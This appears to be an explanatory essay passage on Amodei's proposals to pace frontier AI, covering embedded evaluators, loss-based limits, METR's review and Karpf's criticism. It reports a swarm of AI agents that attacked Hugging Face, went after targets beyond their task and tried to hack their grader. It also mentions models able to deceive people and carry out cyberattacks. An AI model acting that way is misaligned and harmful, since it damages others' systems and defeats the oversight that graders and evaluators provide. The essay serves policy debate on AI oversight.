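1. Every frontier company accepts embedded outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
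2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it raises legal difficulties.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei gives two reasons for the change of view. One is that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which METR's report later supported. The other is that a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

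Amodei also answers an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knew how to use the extra time. He agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. Current models can do both, and researchers can study them.

Limiting the pace of AI progress requires a technical standard for measuring that progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed a figure equivalent to pretraining loss, and suggested that companies commit not to pass certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's loss curve but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss is measured before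 the later training that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write software, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do for an attacker. Loss is easy to calculate and repeat on an agreed text, but researchers have not shown what level is dangerous.

The sharpest criticism is about who would be in charge. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires bank supervisors, and that an evaluator without legal backing would be closer to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Evaluators sitting beside much better-paid engineers will also be tempted to apply for the engineers' jobs.

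Amodei's plan partly meets this objection, since it asks governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators too. METR's work at Anthropic provides some early evidence. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would probably have left that out. But Anthropic had the right to redact the reports, and it heavily redacted the most important evidence. A legal duty could give evaluators access that the company cannot withdraw, and could let a regulator read the redacted passages.

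Amodei believes that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. If DO-178 is a guide, that might be long enough to write the first edition of a standard for cyber tests, but not a mature standard. Drafters in that area also have working methods to start from.
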